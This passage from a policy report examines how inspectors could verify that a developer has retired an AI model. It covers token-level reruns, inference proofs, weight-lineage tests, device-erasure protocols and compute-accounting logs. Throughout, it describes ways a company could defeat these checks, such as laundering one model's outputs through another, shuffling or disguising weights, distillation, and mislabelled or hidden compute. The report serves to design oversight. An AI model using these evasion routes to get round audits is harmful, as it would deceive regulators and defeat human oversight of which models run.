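When the two tokens are the same, the discrepancy is zero. If the two best totals are 12.31 and 12.30, rounding could reverse their order, but the discrepancy would be only 0.01. If a different model had written the answer, the logged token might have a total of only 9, a discrepancy of more than 3. The inspectors cap extreme values, average over many tokens, and compare the result with those from honest runs on the kinds of chip the developer uses.

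In these experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from two kinds of chip, because those runs varied more. An older model would probably differ from its successor by more than a 4-bit copy differs from the original, but a lightly retrained model might differ by less.

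Checking a logged answer is three to five times faster than generating it, so checking 1% of a company's traffic would take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing power used to serve all of it. If A secretly answered one request in 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one of A's. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would also flag about 30 legitimate answers, so they would have to check more work from the same servers before accusing the company. Some real mismatches would also have innocent causes. For example, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that for weeks a bug had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens.

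Software that always adds numbers in the same order can produce identical results on identical equipment, and a rule could require such software at monitored sites. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use a mix of different chips and software.

### Other ways to identify a model

A developer could also keep a compact record of B's internal calculations for each answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a type of record that tolerates rounding differences and takes much less time to check than the original run took. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that such records show that a model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it, so a developer could let A write the answers and then pass them through B to produce the records. Checks that use the random seed don't have this weakness,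 because A's choices would not match B's.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that B produced an answer without showing anyone the weights, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about two months to prove. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a looser proof for commercial models, which anyone could check on an ordinary computer. It would show that nearly all the computation stayed within rounding error of the registered model's, while hiding the weights and even the number of layers. The developer could prove every answer it sold to customers this way, but could still run A on internal work without issuing proofs.

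### Testing whether B comes from A

A developer could change a few of model A's weights, register the result as model B, and claim to have retired A. The two models' fingerprints would differ completely, so to catch this, inspectors need a test of whether two models share an ancestor. The same test would help them check the lineage record that determines when a model counts as new. B may legitimately descend from A, as long as the developer has declared it.

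*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's internal units have no natural order. Training starts from random weights, so unit 1 in one model is equally likely to resemble any unit in an unrelated model. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units have the same positions. If they do, the models almost certainly started from the same weights. Because every order is equally likely for unrelated models, the test gives an exact p-value, the probability of such a strong match by chance.

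Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models with the same architecture. Their test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models had received additional training equal to 37.5% of the original training data, which is above the one-third threshold at which the EU counts a model as new. The test can therefore link two models even when the later one has been retrained enough to count as new.

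Anyone can defeat the exact test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. A second version matches the two models' units in two ways, using two parts of each layer that a shuffle has to rearrange together, and checks whether the matches agree. It also identified every related pair of models, and it still worked when the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It has no guaranteed error rate, and it gave a value of 0.027 for one pair of separately trained models, which would be a false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. Inspectors could set a far stricter threshold, because the values for related models are much lower.

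Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the shuffling problem by multiplying together the weight matrices in each block of the model. The product $M$ doesn't depend on the order of the units inside the block. Training gives every model's product a similar component along the diagonal, so they subtract it:

$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\, I.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of $M$, $d$ is the width of $M$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method then measures how similar $R$ is in the two models, averaged over all blocks. A score near 1 means shared ancestry, and a score near 0 means none.

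In small models with about 30 million weights, descendants scored at least 0.855 and unrelated models at most 0.004. Two close relatives of Meta's Llama 2 scored above 0.99, while Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models scored no more than 0.0004. Despite this wide gap, a comparison with only seven unrelated models can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight. The score doesn't show which model came first. A determined developer might also be able to disguise a model's ancestry. In one small experiment, doing so until the score fell to the detection threshold reduced the model's performance by only 1.5%.

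Both methods need the weights. Comparing the two models' outputs does not, but it is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of Code Llama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test. A model predicts text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early. If model B predicts model A's late training examples better than A's early ones, B probably comes from A. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested.

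This test needs a record of the order of A's training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues had in mind a developer who suspects someone else of using its model. Under a replacement rule, the developer is the suspect, so it would have to register a fingerprint of the training order before it had any reason to falsify the record.

| Test | What inspectors need | Main result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
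| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights, same architecture | Found all 69 related pairs | Fails if someone shuffles the units |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust version | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs | No guaranteed error rate |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, same depth and width | Separated all related and unrelated pairs | Few models for setting the threshold |
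| Kuditipudi and colleagues | A's training order and B's token probabilities | Strong evidence in all but six of over 40 cases | Depends on honest training records |

Distillation remains the largest gap in verification. If the developer trains B from fresh random weights on A's answers, tests that compare weights won't detect that the two models are related, even if B behaves almost exactly like A. Inspectors would have to look for A's answers in B's training data or for evidence of the computing time used to generate them.

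### Why deletion can't be proved

To prove that it has kept no copy of a retired model, a developer would have to open every drive it could own to inspection, and the half-terabyte of weights in a large model fits on a drive the size of a thumb. It could prove that it still had a copy just by producing the file. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this uneven burden of proof among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

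Inspectors can get evidence that one known device has been erased. In the simplest method, they send it enough random data to fill its memory, then ask for a fingerprint of the contents, calculated with a key they have just revealed. The device can answer correctly only if it has kept all the random data, which leaves no room for the old contents. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested several such methods for clearing malicious software from small, cheap connected devices. They found the methods workable, although slow devices could take several seconds, and no method was best in all conditions.

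A data centre would be much harder to check. Filling one petabyte of storage with random data over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than nine days. The storage would also have to be disconnected from the network during the test, since the data centre could otherwise put the random data on another machine and keep the data it was supposed to erase. Cloud companies can use a related method, called proof of space, to show that they have set aside storage, but *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) explains that existing versions leave too much of the memory unaccounted for.

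Even a perfect proof that one device has been erased cannot rule out a copy on another. Such a proof would be most useful for clearing servers known to have held A before the developer uses them for something else. Deletion would be more credible if the weights had never left one secure site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights inside a highly secure, closely monitored data centre, though for a different purpose, to oversee every copy of a model in use. A replacement rule could require this from the day a model enters service.

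### Showing that nobody uses A

A stored copy of a retired model does nothing until someone runs it on chips. If inspectors can account for all the work done on the chips they know about, the developer can run the model only on hidden chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this kind of checking compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors rerun a sample of that work, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

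That argument works better against a banned training run than against a retired model. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, but a retired model with a trillion 4-bit weights can run on seven H100s. No realistic audit could account for every group of seven chips in a company that owns 100,000, though an audit could rule out running the retired model on a large scale.

The developer could also ask another company to run A on its behalf. Lifland raises a similar problem for rules that delay the internal use of new models, because auditors would have to check that a company isn't having the restricted work done elsewhere and using the results.

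### Dean and Larsen's audited logs

The most detailed plan for such records is the one behind the audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026. The logs would cover all of a company's chip-hours, and the company would publish a summary perhaps every two weeks. The entries would differ by type of work:

| Type of work | Names the model? | Keeps the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | No | No, but lists the code and datasets |
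| Answering customers | Yes | Unless the customer has forbidden storage |
| Internal use of models | Yes | Unless storage is forbidden |
| Monitoring for misuse | Yes | Unless storage of the monitored text is forbidden |

The purpose is to show how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, so a replacement rule would need some changes. Research jobs should name every model they load, because a developer might use one model to score another's training answers. Each name should point to the model's registered fingerprint. Inspectors would have nothing to rerun for text that the developer can't keep, so the developer would have to prove in some other way which model it used.

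Dean and Larsen consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. Their error figure of about 6% is an estimate, not a trial result, and assumes additional audit measures. It also depends on auditors finding computing power that the company uses elsewhere and correctly classifying research that improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen worry most about failures at these two tasks, partly because both can happen without deliberate deception.

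If the error is 6% of all computing power, a company with 100,000 H100s could have 6,000 unaccounted for, enough to run about 850 copies of a trillion-weight model. Idle chips need checking too, and in Dean and Larsen's example they make up another 7% of the total. Power meters could help show that those chips are idle.

The 6% also applies to the division of computing power between research and customers, while a replacement rule depends on which model ran. A developer could run model A and log the job as model B, and that division would still be correct. Inspectors could use the logs to decide where to look, but they would have to rerun jobs to find out which model did the work.

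### What inspectors could check now

| Claim | Can inspectors check it today? | What the developer has to reveal | Depends on complete chip records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wrote the logged answers | Yes, if they have access to the weights | Weights, and a sample of requests and answers | No |
| B's declared ancestry is true | Partly, but not for distillation | Both sets of weights, or training records | No |
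| A known device no longer holds A | On small devices | Access to the device | No |
| A isn't in large-scale use at declared sites | Partly | Logs of all work and a sample of the contents | Yes, for those sites |
| A isn't running anywhere | No | Logs from every site | Yes, for all chips |
| No copy of A exists | No | No disclosure would be enough | Even complete records wouldn't prove it |

The risk to secrecy depends on the test and on who inspects. For a lineage test, both sets of weights can stay in a sealed room, and only the score has to leave it. Reruns are more intrusive because the sample may contain customers' private conversations or military work. A domestic regulator could protect this material with confidentiality rules and criminal penalties, much as tax and banking authorities do, but a state would be unlikely to accept a rival's promise of secrecy.

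Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified site for the confidential calculations. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including secret military uses of AI, so a domestic rule limited to commercial models could probably start sooner. It could first require registered fingerprints and random reruns, which developers could start without new chips.
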